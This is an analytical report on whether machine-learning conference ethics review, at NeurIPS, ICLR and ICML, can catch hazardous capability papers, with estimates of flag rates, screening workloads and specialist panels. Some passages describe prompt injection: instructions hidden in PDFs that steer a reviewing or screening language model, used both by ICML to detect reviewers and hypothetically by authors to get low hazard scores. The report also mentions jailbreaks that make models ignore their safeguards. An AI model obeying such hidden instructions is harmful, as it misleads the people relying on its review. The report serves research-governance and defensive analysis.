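Stanford's review began in 2020, the year of the NeurIPS pilot. Its founders cite NeurIPS as an example of a requirement that conferences enforce only at the end of the research. They wanted to fill that gap, and they name Microsoft's ethics programme as their inspiration. NeurIPS may have helped them see the need for an earlier review, but calling it the impetus overstates its role.

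Microsoft Research's *Ethics Review Program & IRB* page dates the company's programme to 2013, seven years before the NeurIPS pilot. This does not prove Luccioni and colleagues wrong, because they may have meant a newer effort at Microsoft.

There seems to be no public statement from DeepMind that confirms the claim. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Looking before we leap* (2022) explains that such claims are hard to check because most of what is known about company ethics committees comes from the companies, and many keep their procedures and decisions private. The chairs may have heard about DeepMind's reasons from colleagues. Iason Gabriel, who led the 2020 pilot, worked at DeepMind, so the company and the conference could easily have picked up ideas from each other.

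Some people who have organised conference ethics reviews go on to work on the subject for their employers. Jennifer Wortman Vaughan of Microsoft Research was a NeurIPS program chair in 2021 and later helped to develop an impact assessment form for industry researchers. While designing the form, Deng, Barocas and Wortman Vaughan (2024), in *Supporting Industry Computing Researchers…*, interviewed 25 such researchers at several companies. They found that pressure to innovate quickly discouraged researchers from considering the harms of their work, and that companies gave them too little support for doing so. Any internal reviews that NeurIPS had inspired by then had not given many of these researchers the help they needed.

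## Would the present process stop a hazardous capability result?

The present process probably would not stop a hazardous capability result. Technical reviewers flag ordinary ethical problems inconsistently, so they would likely miss many hazardous results too, and a paper they did catch would often already be public. A conference has more influence over what authors release alongside a paper, such as code or model weights (the learned numbers that make a model work), and over how much attention the paper gets than over whether the result becomes public.

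### What such a result might be

A hazardous capability result is a finding, method, model or dataset whose publication would materially help someone cause large-scale harm. It could be a training method that enables a freely downloadable language model to give competent instructions for making a dangerous pathogen, or an AI agent that breaks into hospital networks without human help. A paper that repeats what textbooks or public models already provide would not qualify, so a reviewer has to know what is already available in order to recognise a hazardous result.

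Very few papers would meet this definition. *BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for whether language models refuse dangerous biology questions, refers to the "tiny fraction" of information that could lead to catastrophe if misused. The phrase describes biological information in general, and nobody seems to have counted the hazardous papers at a machine learning conference.

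Papers that measure a danger are harder to classify. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) reports that language models let people with limited training in bioscience perform at or above expert level on computer-based biology tasks. Governments need to know that a lack of expertise is less of a barrier than it used to be, but that information would also be useful to someone planning an attack. The researchers published aggregated results and left out operational detail. Their paper is probably not hazardous under the definition above, though a full record of what the models told the participants might be.

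### One paper's path through NeurIPS

Suppose a team builds an AI agent that finds unknown flaws in widely used software and writes working attacks on them. The team wants defenders to find the flaws before attackers do. It submits a paper on the agent to the NeurIPS main track and plans to release the agent's code and weights.

The team starts with the checklist and answers "yes" to the question about safeguards, because users will have to accept a code of conduct before downloading the agent. The NeurIPS Code of Ethics gives this safeguard as its example, so the answer is hard to fault.

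The paper then goes to technical reviewers, who probably know more about training agents than about securing hospitals. The NeurIPS 2025 program chairs acknowledged that their existing reviewers "may not be topically qualified" for some of the field's new subjects. A reviewer without a security background can tell whether the agent outperforms earlier ones, but may not know whether the flaws it finds are trivial or could shut down a power station.

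A reviewer who is uneasy about a paper has to choose a category to flag it. The NeurIPS form reproduced in *AI-Assisted Peer Review Across Research Communities* gives consent, surveillance and data storage as examples of "Privacy and Security", and human rights as the example for harmful applications. A reviewer could flag hacking or pathogen risks under either category, but neither would prompt anyone to think about them.

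Reviewers may also never see the most dangerous material. NeurIPS does not require them to read supplementary material, which can include up to 100 MB of code and data. ICLR allows appendices of any length and does not require reviewers to read those either. If the team puts its working attacks in an appendix to save space, the paper could be accepted without any reviewer having looked at them.

If nobody else flags the paper, the area chair still can. But in 2025 NeurIPS had to recruit more area chairs through self-nomination, and more of them than usual were new to the job.

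If someone does flag a hazardous result, the ethics reviewers may not specialize in that kind of harm. In the only published breakdown of their expertise, from 2021, Bengio and colleagues counted 92 of 105 reviewers with expertise in bias and fairness and 34 with expertise in privacy and security. Their list had no category for biology or weapons. An ethics reviewer who knows little about software security may ask only for a longer discussion of misuse.

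Recommending mitigations works well for a paper with a fixable problem. If the method itself is dangerous, mitigation would have to remove the paper's main contribution.

The program chairs could reject the paper as an extreme case, although no rule mentions hazardous capabilities. NeurIPS has invited teams to revise and resubmit after past rejections, but that invitation would be odd when the finding should not be public at all.

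If the program chairs accept the paper, the team uploads a final version. NeurIPS strongly encourages authors to release code and data at this point, and its handbook describes no further check of what they release. The team can publish the agent in full unless the chairs made restricted access a condition of acceptance.

### How many papers would reviewers flag?

The 2021 consistency experiment allows a rough estimate. Suppose that 20 of the 21,575 papers submitted to the NeurIPS main track in 2025, or about one in 1,080, were hazardous. Suppose also that each independently had a 14% chance of being flagged, the rate at which one committee repeated the other's flag in the experiment (3 times out of 22). On average, about 3 of the 20 would be flagged and 17 would not.

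On these assumptions, reviewers would flag 20 × 0.14 = 2.8 hazardous papers, or about three. The other 17 would continue through review like any other paper. There is a 5% chance that reviewers would flag none of the 20.

The three flagged hazardous papers would be easy to overlook among the other flagged papers. At the 5.48% flag rate that NeurIPS (2024) reported, reviewers would have flagged about 1,180 papers in 2025, of which about one in 400 would be hazardous. With two ethics reviews per paper, about six of the 641 ethics reviewers NeurIPS listed that year would have read a hazardous paper, and the other 99% would have had no practice at recognising one.

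The figure of 20 is invented, but it doesn't affect the share that reviewers would miss. The 14% matters much more, and it could be too high or too low. It measures how often two committees agreed, and many of the flags in 2021 were mistaken. If half of each committee's flags were mistaken but the three shared ones were correct, the chance of flagging a paper with a real problem would be about 27%.

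Reviewers would presumably be even more likely to flag an obvious hazard, since they need no training in ethics to be alarmed by instructions for a weapon. But some hazards are harder to spot than ordinary ethics concerns. A machine learning researcher can look up whether a dataset has been withdrawn, but may not be able to tell a method for designing a dangerous molecule from a method for designing a drug.

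| Chance that reviewers flag a hazardous paper | Flagged, out of 20 | Missed | Chance of flagging all 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1 | 19 | Negligible |
| 14% | 2.8 | 17.2 | Negligible |
| 27% | 5.4 | 14.6 | Negligible |
| 50% | 10 | 10 | About one in a million |
| 90% | 18 | 2 | 12% |
| 99% | 19.8 | 0.2 | 82% |

A glaring hazard could plausibly have a 90% chance of being flagged. If four reviewers judge a paper independently, each needs only a 44% chance of raising a flag for the paper to have a 90% chance of getting at least one. However, reviewers tend to share gaps in knowledge. Four machine learning researchers who know no virology will probably all miss a hazard that a virologist would see, and adding a fifth would hardly help.

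A review process that catches 90% of problem papers still lets two out of 20 through. That rate would be excellent for ordinary ethics concerns, because one more paper that uses a withdrawn dataset does limited damage. But a single hazardous result could do enormous damage, so a conference would need to catch almost all of them.

A flag also doesn't mean that the conference will act. In 2021, NeurIPS acted on only nine of the 43 or so flagged papers that were otherwise on course for acceptance. If it treated hazardous papers the same way, it would act on fewer than one of the three on average. That estimate is likely too low, because the program chairs would probably take a paper about a weapon more seriously than one missing a paragraph about bias.

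At the 2025 acceptance rate of 24.5%, NeurIPS would also reject about 15 of the 20 for ordinary reasons, without anyone noticing the hazard. Their authors would still have the results, and the reviews would give them several pages of advice on how to improve them.

### The paper may already be public

NeurIPS's *Call For Papers 2026* (2026) set a paper deadline of May 6 and a decision date of September 24. The main ethics review period began on July 6. A team that posted a preprint on the day of the deadline would have had its work online for two months before that period began and for 20 weeks before NeurIPS made its decision.

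Conferences deliberately let authors post preprints before review ends. NeurIPS wants authors to be able to establish the date of their work and share it promptly, and its paper template has a setting for preprints. ICLR also permits preprints during review. It describes releasing papers on the preprint server arXiv before review as "an overwhelmingly common practice" on the page for its blog post track, *A more open process*.

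The rules on earlier work give authors another reason to post quickly. In 2026, NeurIPS told reviewers not to reject a paper merely because similar work had appeared after March 1, whether as a preprint or a published paper. If a rival team had posted a similar agent in February, reviewers could have held that against a paper submitted in May. A team that kept its result private until after an ethics review would risk losing credit for it.

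Rejecting a paper does not remove it from preprint servers or its authors' websites, which NeurIPS does not control. NeurIPS could make acceptance conditional on the team taking down its code, but anyone who had already downloaded the code would still have it.

ICLR has a more serious problem because it publishes rejected and withdrawn papers itself. It tells authors that submissions "cannot be deleted or modified", so if the team realised in October that its attack agent was too dangerous to publish, withdrawing the paper would not take it offline. The organisers could presumably remove a paper in an emergency, but the author guidelines include no such exception.

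ICLR could reject a hazardous paper on ethical grounds and still make it public. NeurIPS is safer in this respect because it keeps rejected papers private unless their authors choose to release them.

### Who sees the paper before the ethics reviewers

Even if the authors post no preprint, several reviewers read the paper before any ethics review. In 2026, NeurIPS reviewers could start reviewing more than five weeks before the main ethics review period. NeurIPS forbids reviewers to share submissions, use the ideas or code in their own work, or give papers to language models it has not approved.

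Most reviewers probably follow the rules, but some don't. ICML caught the reviewers behind its 497 desk rejections by hiding instructions in the papers it sent out, which made a language model leave telltale signs in any review it wrote (Library Learning Space, 2026). A copy on an AI company's servers is much less dangerous than a public preprint, but these cases show that a conference can't rely on every reviewer to keep a hazardous paper confidential.

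Someone could also become a reviewer to see unpublished work. The 2025 NeurIPS chairs saw evidence that some participants were acting in bad faith, and took steps against fake reviewer accounts and groups of researchers who trade favourable reviews. They were worried about unfair acceptances, but a fake account would also let its owner read any papers assigned to it. The owner could not be sure of getting a particular paper.

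The submission system is another weak point. According to ICLR, the OpenReview flaw that exposed the identities of its authors and reviewers had existed for three weeks before someone exploited it. That person released names but no confidential papers. A similar flaw that exposed papers would matter more at NeurIPS, where most rejected work is supposed to stay private.

### Submitting to another conference

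A rejected team can submit to another conference, where reviewers may never learn about the ethics flag. NeurIPS tells reviewers not to look for earlier reviews of a resubmitted paper, because those reviews could reveal who wrote it. It also tells reviewers who recognise a paper from another conference not to assume that it is unchanged. These rules are sensible for judging scientific merit because they give authors a fresh start, but they also mean that reviewers can miss a warning about a hazard, even when it is on ICLR's public website.

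Even if each conference's review catches most hazardous papers, many can still get through if authors need to pass only one. Suppose a team can try three conferences, each with a 90% chance of catching the hazard. The chance that all three catch it is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 73%, so about 27% of such papers would get past at least one. With a 50% chance at each conference, about 88% would, and even with a 99% chance, about 3% would.

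The 27% assumes that each conference's judgment is independent, which is unlikely because some hazards are easier to spot than others. In the extreme case, all three conferences would catch the same 90% of papers and miss the same 10%, so only 10% would get through. The true figure is probably between 10% and 27%. A paper that passed the ethics check would still have to be accepted on its scientific merit.

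But authors can make more than three attempts. With six independent attempts, 47% of papers would get past at least one conference.

The team may not even have to wait for a rejection. In 2026, the deadline for ICLR abstracts was September 11, four weeks after the emergency ethics review period at NeurIPS ended. NeurIPS forbids authors to submit the same work elsewhere while it is under review, but they can withdraw it at any time. If the team received a damning ethics review in August, it could withdraw the paper and submit it to ICLR before the NeurIPS program chairs decided. ICLR would then publish the paper in December, even if it had rejected the paper.

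### Results that no conference can stop

Companies can release hazardous results without submitting them to a conference. A company can publish a model's weights or sell access to the model, and describe it in a report on its own website. Any ethics review would then be the company's own. The companies with the most capable models probably have the least need for the prestige of a conference paper.

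Sometimes the harm comes from many papers together, as NeurIPS has acknowledged, so there is no single paper to stop. Suppose ten teams in turn each make an attack agent 20% faster. Each improvement is modest, but the last agent is about six times as fast as the original (1.2^10 ≈ 6.2). A reviewer who objected to the seventh paper would have to explain why the first six were acceptable.

The improvements may not look related to the harm. The people in the novice study got help from general-purpose language models, which improve largely through research on training and reasoning that has no particular connection to biology. Few reviewers would flag a paper on faster training because it might eventually help someone make a pathogen. The exemptions for speculative uses of general methods are reasonable for any one paper, but they leave ethics review with almost no influence over how these capabilities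 develop.

### The nearest real cases

No conference has published a clear example of a hazardous capability result that its ethics review stopped. The closest cases are about computer security.

One example is the set of NeurIPS papers in 2021 that described attacks on deployed systems without prior disclosure to the operators. Bengio and colleagues did not name the systems or say how many papers there were. Telling the operators first would have solved most of the problem, because they could then have fixed the flaws. The one main-track paper that NeurIPS rejected on ethical grounds that year may have been closer to a hazardous capability result, but the chairs did not reveal its subject.

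Attacks on language models raised the same issue at ACL 2024. In their report to ACL, the ethics chairs recommended seeking legal guidance before the research starts and giving the company advance warning. They did not say whether any of the three papers ACL accepted despite major ethical issues were about attacks.

Advance warning works when a company runs the model on its own servers and can update it for everyone at once. It works much less well for a model whose weights anyone can download, because people can keep using the old version after the developer fixes it.

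These attacks were probably much less dangerous than a hazardous capability result. Many are "jailbreaks", which make a model ignore its safeguards, so the danger depends on what the model can do without those safeguards. A weak model may be able to do little more than write insults, but a jailbreak paper is much more serious if the model can guide a novice through laboratory work. Reviewers who have seen dozens of harmless jailbreak papers may not notice when one is dangerous.

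In the best recent examples from biology, researchers chose on their own to limit what they released. *BioSecBench-Refusal* (2026) contains 107 tests of how AI agents handle biosecurity risks. The researchers published only two paired examples and restricted access to the full set, which they describe as accepted practice in biosecurity. In the novice study, the researchers acknowledged in their impact statement that drawing attention to the danger could itself be harmful, but decided an early warning was worth that risk.

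No conference appears to have required either precaution. The researchers were already thinking about biosecurity, and they would have been careful without a checklist. Ethics review would matter more for a machine learning team that had moved into biology without knowing these customs.

Research on hazardous capabilities does reach the conferences. A study of how well language models use protein design tools, cited in *BioSecBench-Refusal*, was presented at a NeurIPS 2025 workshop on biosecurity safeguards. NeurIPS lets authors submit the same work to a workshop and to the main conference, so people can see a result before the main conference has reviewed it.

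No public report from 2025 or 2026 describes a large machine learning conference rejecting a paper, or imposing conditions on it, because of a biological or cyber capability. This is weak evidence that it never happened, since NeurIPS has published no ethics outcomes for those years. If the program chairs had privately persuaded a team not to release a dangerous model, outsiders would probably not know.

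### What a conference can still do

The best argument for the process is that researchers care a lot about getting into these conferences. Nishi and colleagues note that the major conferences influence which research receives attention and legitimacy, and so share responsibility for what they promote. If researchers knew that NeurIPS would refuse a certain kind of work, some would choose other projects, and doctoral students would have a particularly strong reason to do so. This could prevent a hazardous result from ever existing, which is better than catching it in review, but it requires researchers to know what the conference would refuse.

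A conference can also limit the attention a result gets after the preprint is out. Thousands of preprints appear every month, and most people never hear of them. NeurIPS 2025 had about 26,000 registrants and 87 talks, according to NeurIPS, so being chosen for a talk signals to many people that a result is worth their time. Refusing a talk would not stop an expert already following the subject, but it might keep the work from reaching less knowledgeable people who could misuse it. Refusing a poster would have less effect, because each poster competes for attention with more than 5,000 others.

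Conditions on release are probably the most useful tool. A description of the attack agent would help a skilled team with enough time and computing power build its own version, but the finished agent would let almost anyone launch attacks. NeurIPS could accept the paper on condition that the researchers give the weights only to security organisations they have vetted and remove the working attacks from the appendix. This could keep the most dangerous part away from most people, even if the preprint is public.

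Ethics review is also better timed to affect the release of code and weights than the release of text. NeurIPS reviewers must keep submitted code confidential, and authors are supposed to provide public links once their papers are accepted. Some teams will therefore post a preprint in May but release their code in the autumn, after the ethics reviewers have given their advice. Authors may also be willing to comply, as all eight teams with conditional acceptances were in 2021.

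The conference loses most of this leverage once the paper is published. If the team released the weights a year later, NeurIPS could revoke the paper's publication status but could not get the weights back. The team could also refuse the condition, withdraw the paper and release everything immediately. A student who did this would lose a publication that might have helped them get a job, but a company with a product to launch would lose very little.

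## What would a conference need in order to screen for hazardous results?

To screen for hazardous results, a conference would need a written definition of them, a low-effort way to pick out the few papers that need a specialist's review, and specialists who can judge those papers confidentially. No large machine learning conference appears to have built such a screen. ICML and NeurIPS showed in 2026 that they can enforce a rule on hundreds of papers at once when software can detect the violation, but hazards are much harder for software to detect.

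Conferences do not have enough people to send every paper to ethics review. Two ethics reviews for each of the 21,575 main-track papers at NeurIPS 2025 would have meant 43,150 reviews. If each person reviewed five papers, the most that NeurIPS asked of volunteers in 2026, the conference would have needed 8,630 ethics reviewers. It had 641, who could have covered about 1,600 papers, or 7%. For comparison, ICLR 2026 used 18,054 people for all its technical reviews.

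A conference would have to sort papers before ethics review even if it waited for the technical reviews and screened only accepted papers. NeurIPS accepted about 5,290 of those submissions, and two ethics reviews for each would still take more than 2,100 people.

### Defining a hazard

A usable definition of a hazardous result has to list the subjects it covers and set a limit on how much a result can help a wrongdoer. Biology already has such lists. Sharma, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *The Biosecurity Blind Spot*, screened biology preprints using criteria based on American oversight rules and the control list of the Australia Group, a group of countries that coordinates export controls. The criteria include making a pathogen more virulent, able to infect new hosts or resistant to a drug. They point out that the official rules are organised around particular pathogens and agents, so the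 outputs of biological AI models, such as new protein designs, can fall outside them.

*NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues, 2026) contains the closest thing to a list of hazardous results for AI, though its purpose is to get NeurIPS to demand better evidence when a paper claims that a powerful model is safe. The proposed rules would cover any paper that reports testing whether a model helps with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, carries out cyberattacks on its own, copies itself or deceives people strategically. They would apply whatever the result, so authors could not avoid the rules by playing down what they found.

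A conference could adopt this trigger for hazards. It is easy to apply, because a reader only has to check whether the paper reports such a test. It would cover the attack agent described earlier, whose authors would measure how well its attacks work. It would miss a protein design method whose authors never considered toxins, though they may need a specialist's advice more than any other team.

The amount of help is harder to define because it depends on what is already public, so it changes whenever a better model comes out. Vishwarupe and colleagues suggest that NeurIPS revisit their thresholds every year, and a hazard threshold would need revising at least that often.

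The easiest screen to add would be another checklist question asking authors whether their paper meets the definition. Some authors would not recognise that their work does. *Recognition Without Mitigation* (2025) examined papers on language-model agents that carry out cyberattacks, where the potential for misuse is very obvious, and found that only 57% acknowledged it. A direct question would probably get more authors to acknowledge the potential for misuse, but it would not catch those who prefer to answer "no". The conference would also need to test a language model carefully before leaving the checking to it, since the NeurIPS checklist assistant gave full marks to invented answers.

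### Sorting by keyword or language model

In the most relevant test of automated sorting, Sharma and colleagues screened the titles and abstracts of 52,713 preprints posted on the biology server bioRxiv in 2024 and 2025. A keyword filter searched for the names of dangerous agents, laboratory techniques and policy terms, and kept 2,361 preprints, or 4.5%. The language model GPT-4.1 then read the most recent 1,000 of these three times each and scored them from 0 to 5 on 17 criteria. The researchers flagged the 232 preprints that averaged at least 3 on at least one criterion. If the other 1,361 were flagged at the same rate, the two steps together would select about 1% of all the preprints.

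The table applies these rates to NeurIPS 2025, alongside the alternatives.

| First sorting | Papers sent on | People needed for two reviews each |
|---|---|---|
| None | 21,575 | 8,630 |
| Only papers accepted on merit | 5,290 | 2,120 |
| Technical reviewers' flags, at the 2024 rate | 1,180 | 470 |
| Keywords, at the bioRxiv rate | 970 | 390 |
| Keywords and then a language model, at the bioRxiv rates | 220 | 90 |

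The last two rows are only a rough guide. Few machine learning papers mention pathogens, but many contain words such as "attack" and "adversarial", so a keyword list for cyber hazards could keep far more than 4.5%. The share also depends heavily on the choice of list. *A Biosecurity Agent for Lifecycle LLM Biosecurity Alignment* (2025) applied keyword filters of three strengths to CORD-19, a collection of coronavirus research, and removed 0.46%, 20.87% and 70.40% of the records. A conference could adjust its list to get almost any workload, but it would not know which hazards it had missed as a result.

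Sharma and colleagues can't say how many hazards their method missed, because no specialists checked the results on a large scale. They also used only titles and abstracts, but the dangerous details are usually in the methods, supplements and code.

The model's scores were not very consistent either. The researchers measured agreement between the three readings with Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. None of the 17 criteria reached 0.80, the usual standard for reliable conclusions, and eight reached 0.67, the minimum for tentative ones. Two of the least consistent criteria were synthesis routes (0.33) and weaponisation details (0.40), which a hazard screen would particularly need to get right. The scores also depended on which model was used. GPT-4.1 gave the keyword-selected preprints an average score of 1.16, about six times the average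 from gpt-oss-120b.

This kind of screen seldom raises false alarms on unrelated work. When the researchers scored 500 random preprints from arXiv, which hosts mostly physics, mathematics and computer science, the average score was 0.001.

Even a good screen would mostly refer harmless papers, because hazardous ones are rare. Suppose again that 20 of the 21,575 submissions are hazardous, and that the screen refers 90% of them and 1% of the harmless ones. It would refer 18 hazardous papers and about 216 harmless ones, so only one referral in 13 would be correct. If it referred 5% of the harmless papers, only about one referral in 61 would be correct.

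Automated sorting also creates new ways for papers to leak. A conference that used an outside company's model would send that company every unpublished submission. *Local AI pre-screening for human triple-blind peer review in health sciences* (2026) proposes that a journal run downloadable models on its own computers, which would avoid this. Even then, anyone who stole the list of referred papers would know which unpublished work in the field was most dangerous.

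Authors could also try to fool the screen by leaving revealing words out of the abstract or hiding an instruction in the PDF that tells the model to give a low score. ICML already treats hidden instructions to language models as abuse. According to *What's New in ICML 2026 Peer Review* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026), ICML can reject every paper by anyone listed as an author on the offending paper, including group leaders who knew nothing about the hidden instruction.

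### Automated enforcement at ICML and NeurIPS

ICML's 497 desk rejections in 2026 show how well a machine check can work. Reviewers under the stricter of two policies had agreed not to use language models at all. For each submission, the organisers drew two phrases at random from a list of 170,000 and hid an instruction in the PDF telling any language model to include both in its review. The chance of drawing a particular pair was less than one in ten billion, so a review that contained both phrases had almost certainly come from a model that had read the PDF.

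The organisers found 795 such reviews, about 1% of the total, written by 506 people, and a human checked each one. Of these people, 398 had been designated to review on behalf of their own submissions, and ICML rejected those submissions, about 2% of all papers. It later estimated a 0.0001 probability that it had wrongly flagged any review.

ICML achieved this accuracy by accepting that it would miss many cases. In tests, most models followed the hidden instruction more than 80% of the time, but a reviewer could remove the instruction or reword the output, and the method was public for almost the whole review period. The program chairs thought it might catch only some of the most careless cases.

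NeurIPS relied on a less certain method in its Position Paper Track, which publishes arguments about the field rather than new results. The track's 2026 rules allowed AI only for copy-editing and similar changes to the text. As NeurIPS (2026) explains in *AI-Generated Papers in the NeurIPS 2026 Position Paper Track*, the chairs ran the submissions through Pangram, a commercial detector that divides a paper into short stretches of text and reports the share it considers AI-generated. They desk-rejected 178 papers, or 18.4%:

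- 77 that scored at least 90%
- 79 that scored at least 80% and had further evidence against them, such as an author with another desk-rejected paper
- 22 that scored at least 50% and whose authors had denied using AI or declared nothing

These authors normally could not appeal. Another 123 papers scored between 80% and 90%, and they also faced rejection unless their authors showed earlier drafts.

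The chairs tested the detector first. None of 159 papers from FAccT 2022, which predate ChatGPT, scored 50% or more. The chairs also had a language model edit or rewrite ten passages in various ways, and the detector flagged none of the clearly permitted edits. Ten passages is a small sample to justify so many rejections, although the chairs also cited audits that found a false positive rate below 0.1%.

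One rejected researcher objected that the detector was uncalibrated. According to PulseAugur's *NeurIPS desk-rejects papers using uncalibrated AI detector*, the researcher ran it on papers by the track's chairs and got scores from 24% to 69%, but accepted that this did not show the chairs had used AI to write them. None of those scores alone would have led to rejection, but 69% could have if the authors had declared no AI use.

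*Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable* (2026) found that Pangram wrongly flagged about 3% of reviews that people had written and then polished with AI. Each review was short enough to count as a single stretch of text, whereas a full paper has many, so a polished paper would be very unlikely to have more than 50% of its text flagged by chance. This reasoning fails if the errors cluster, for instance if an author's style triggers the detector on every page.

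According to *ICLR, LLM-Generated Reviews, and What the Data Shows*, ICLR rejects papers whose authors used language models extensively without disclosing it, but detection tools serve "only as a triage signal" and area chairs review the suspected cases. A hazard screen would also have to use automated tools only for triage and have people review the flagged papers.

### Why a hazard is harder to detect

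A conference would need a set of papers known to be hazardous to test its screening, and nobody has one. ICML had planted the evidence it was looking for, and NeurIPS could test its detector on papers written before ChatGPT existed. A conference could ask specialists to assemble a set of hazardous papers, but it would then have to keep that dangerous research secure.

How hazardous a result is also depends on facts outside the paper, and it can change with time, unlike whether someone copied a review from a language model. The same method for modifying a virus could be alarming one year and standard practice the next. A screener therefore needs up-to-date knowledge of biology, what is already public, and what an attacker would still lack.

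A hazard screen must also miss few hazardous results, whereas ICML could miss most violations and still discourage others. NeurIPS could resolve doubtful cases by asking for earlier drafts, but authors have no similar document that proves their method is harmless.

### A small specialist panel

A hazard screen would need a panel like the one Vishwarupe and colleagues describe for checking evidence for safety claims. Their panel would have five to seven members, drawn from national AI safety institutes and from academics with no ties to the companies. Members would serve three-year terms and step aside if they had worked with the authors in the previous five years. They would see confidential material under a non-disclosure agreement, and a log would record who opened which material. Outside bodies such as the safety institutes would host the material because NeurIPS lacks the secure systems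 and legal agreements to do so.

This panel would take at most five papers per conference in its trial year, but the hypothetical screen above would refer about 234. If each paper had two readers and each reader took five papers, the conference would need about 94 specialists in biology, chemistry and computer security. That is far more than NeurIPS has had among its ethics reviewers in any year for which it has published their expertise.

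A quick first reading would make the numbers manageable. ACL's ethics chairs set aside nearly three quarters of their flags this way in 2024. If a specialist could set aside the same share here, about 60 papers would remain, and seven panel members could each read 17 of them, which is a heavy but possible load. However, people who see a dozen harmless papers for every hazardous one may stop reading carefully. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026), which recommends dual-use review at research institutions, warns that such human review "may become perfunctory".

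The conference could vet panel members and have them sign a non-disclosure agreement instead of requiring government security clearances. Governments mostly give clearances to their own citizens, so requiring them would make it harder for an international conference to draw members from many countries. Without clearances, however, the panel could not use classified information about threats.

It is also unclear how often a panel would block a paper. *AI Scientists as Engines of Discovery* (2026) suggests that the AI field learn from how biosecurity governs dual-use research, including its publication norms. Those norms have rarely prevented publication. *Rapid Proliferation of Pandemic Research* lists the main controversies, including the reconstruction of the 1918 influenza virus, experiments on bird flu and the synthesis of horsepox. In each, the editors and expert bodies ultimately favoured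 publication. Most journals were not looking for such papers. In a survey reported in *One Study, Two Paths*, only 7.7% of 155 life-science journals had a written policy on them, and one editor seemed to think "dual-use" referred to using two methods of peer review.

One reason for this record is that American editors had few options. *A New Approach to Evaluating the Risk–Benefit Equation* explains that under a 1985 government directive, fundamental research is either openly published or classified. Editors almost always published in full, usually after asking for more detail on safety precautions. A conference panel that could only accept or reject would probably do much the same.

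### Screening before technical review

A conference could screen papers before technical reviewers see them, so that fewer people read a hazardous one. NeurIPS had 23 days in 2026 between the paper deadline on May 6 and the start of reviewing on May 29. Software could sort the submissions in the first few days, and the panel could read the 60 or so serious cases in the remaining time. The organisers would have to keep those papers out of the lists reviewers choose from. ICLR would have to finish screening before putting submissions online.

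Screening before technical review wastes work, since about three quarters of the papers the panel read would fail on merit anyway. Cranor, Hazelwood and colleagues (2024), in *Conference Submission and Review Policies to Foster Responsible Computing Research*, suggest that ethics review can come after the technical reviews, with flagged papers accepted conditionally. They also warn that extra checks can delay decisions for some authors, and that organisers should consider the motives of people who raise objections. Late review makes sense for a missing consent form, but screening for hazards early is worth the wasted work unless the authors have already posted a preprint.

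### Accepting the paper and restricting the rest

A panel would have a useful middle option if it could accept a paper on condition that the authors restrict access to its most dangerous parts. *ABC-Bench* (2026), a test of how well AI agents perform biology tasks relevant to biosecurity, shows that this may take little away from a paper. It omits the prompt for one task, "Screening Evasion", but still reports its results, including that models match or exceed experts on some tasks.

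Authors often don't take such precautions unprompted. *Recognition Without Mitigation* found that only 15% of the papers it examined reported a specific countermeasure against misuse. Even among the 31 papers that acknowledged potential misuse, 77% reported none. Requiring precautions for acceptance would therefore change what many authors do.

Restricted release conflicts with the demand for reproducible results, and Vishwarupe and colleagues propose a sensible way to handle the conflict. Authors would normally publish all the material needed to check a claim. If publishing it was too dangerous, the panel would examine the material in private and publish a statement on whether it was adequate. If even the panel could not see it, the authors could mention the claim as background but could not base the paper's main conclusion on it.

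The conference would also have to check that authors kept their commitments. It could withhold the paper from the proceedings until the authors showed that the model was behind an access form and that someone was vetting the applicants. These checks would not address hazards in the text itself. If the method were simple enough to rebuild from two pages of description, the panel would have to ask for cuts or recommend rejection.

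### Shared rules between venues

Authors can take a rejected paper elsewhere, so a screen at one conference would work much better if other conferences knew about its decisions. NeurIPS already tells its sister conferences the names of people it has caught colluding. The organisers of the AAAI conference have also called for coordination on papers under review at two venues at once. *AAAI-26 Dual Submissions* (2026) estimates that there were probably thousands of these among the submissions to AAAI and other venues, and says that conferences need to work out how much to coordinate while keeping submissions confidential.

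A hazard warning might give only the paper's title, its authors and a contact on the first conference's panel, so that a leak would reveal little about the method. But authors can change the title or swap co-authors before resubmitting, and AAAI found that the subtler duplicates greatly slowed its checks. A mistaken warning could also follow a researcher from one conference to the next. To limit the damage, the second conference's panel should read the paper afresh, as Nishi and colleagues propose for ethics flags in general.

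Preprint servers would also have to take part. *Biosecurity in an age of open science* cites an analysis in which 68% of servers did some screening before posting, though what they look for varies. bioRxiv and its medical counterpart medRxiv decline papers that might endanger public health measures. During the COVID pandemic, according to *The Story behind the Science*, they also refused all papers that predicted treatments purely by computer. That rule was meant to keep out flawed work rather than dangerous work, but it shows that a server can exclude a whole category without assessing each paper in depth.

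Sharma and colleagues note that researchers can avoid strict journals by using preprint platforms with looser rules. If only some preprint servers screened for hazards, researchers would likewise switch to the others, and they can always use their own websites. Shared rules would mainly stop people who had not realised that their work was dangerous, or who cared about where it appeared.

### Review at the funding stage

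A funder can review a project before a hazardous result exists. Stanford's Ethics and Society Review works this way, and Bernstein and colleagues consider its link to funding the most important part of the design. The panel can recommend against a grant in rare cases, but the AI institute that funds the grant makes the final decision.

In the first year, the panel went back to the applicants at least once on all of the large proposals and 29% of the small ones. Dual use was among the issues it raised most often. Stanford HAI's *2025 Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence Seed Grants* still lists the review's recommendations among the selection criteria.

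The 41 proposals of that first year are few compared with 21,575 papers, but the European Union has run a similar system on a much larger scale. *Ethics issues identified by applicants and ethics experts in Horizon 2020* describes how the EU's research programme checked every proposal in line for funding. Applicants filled in a checklist. In one part of the programme, staff looked over the proposals with no obvious issues to decide which needed a full screening. Two or more independent experts did the screening, and difficult cases went to a longer assessment. This sequence is close to what a conference would need, though the reviewers had the advantage of reading only proposals that had already passed on merit.

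Funding review also reveals less hazardous detail, because a proposal describes what a team hopes to build and usually not how to build it. But it relies on applicants to admit the risks, and Prunkl and colleagues point out that funders tend to ask about public benefits, which gives applicants little reason to mention harms. There is little public evidence on how well funding review works for misuse in particular. Three large British funders introduced such reviews in 2005, but *Why has Not There been More Research of Concern?* reported little public explanation of how these assessments are done.

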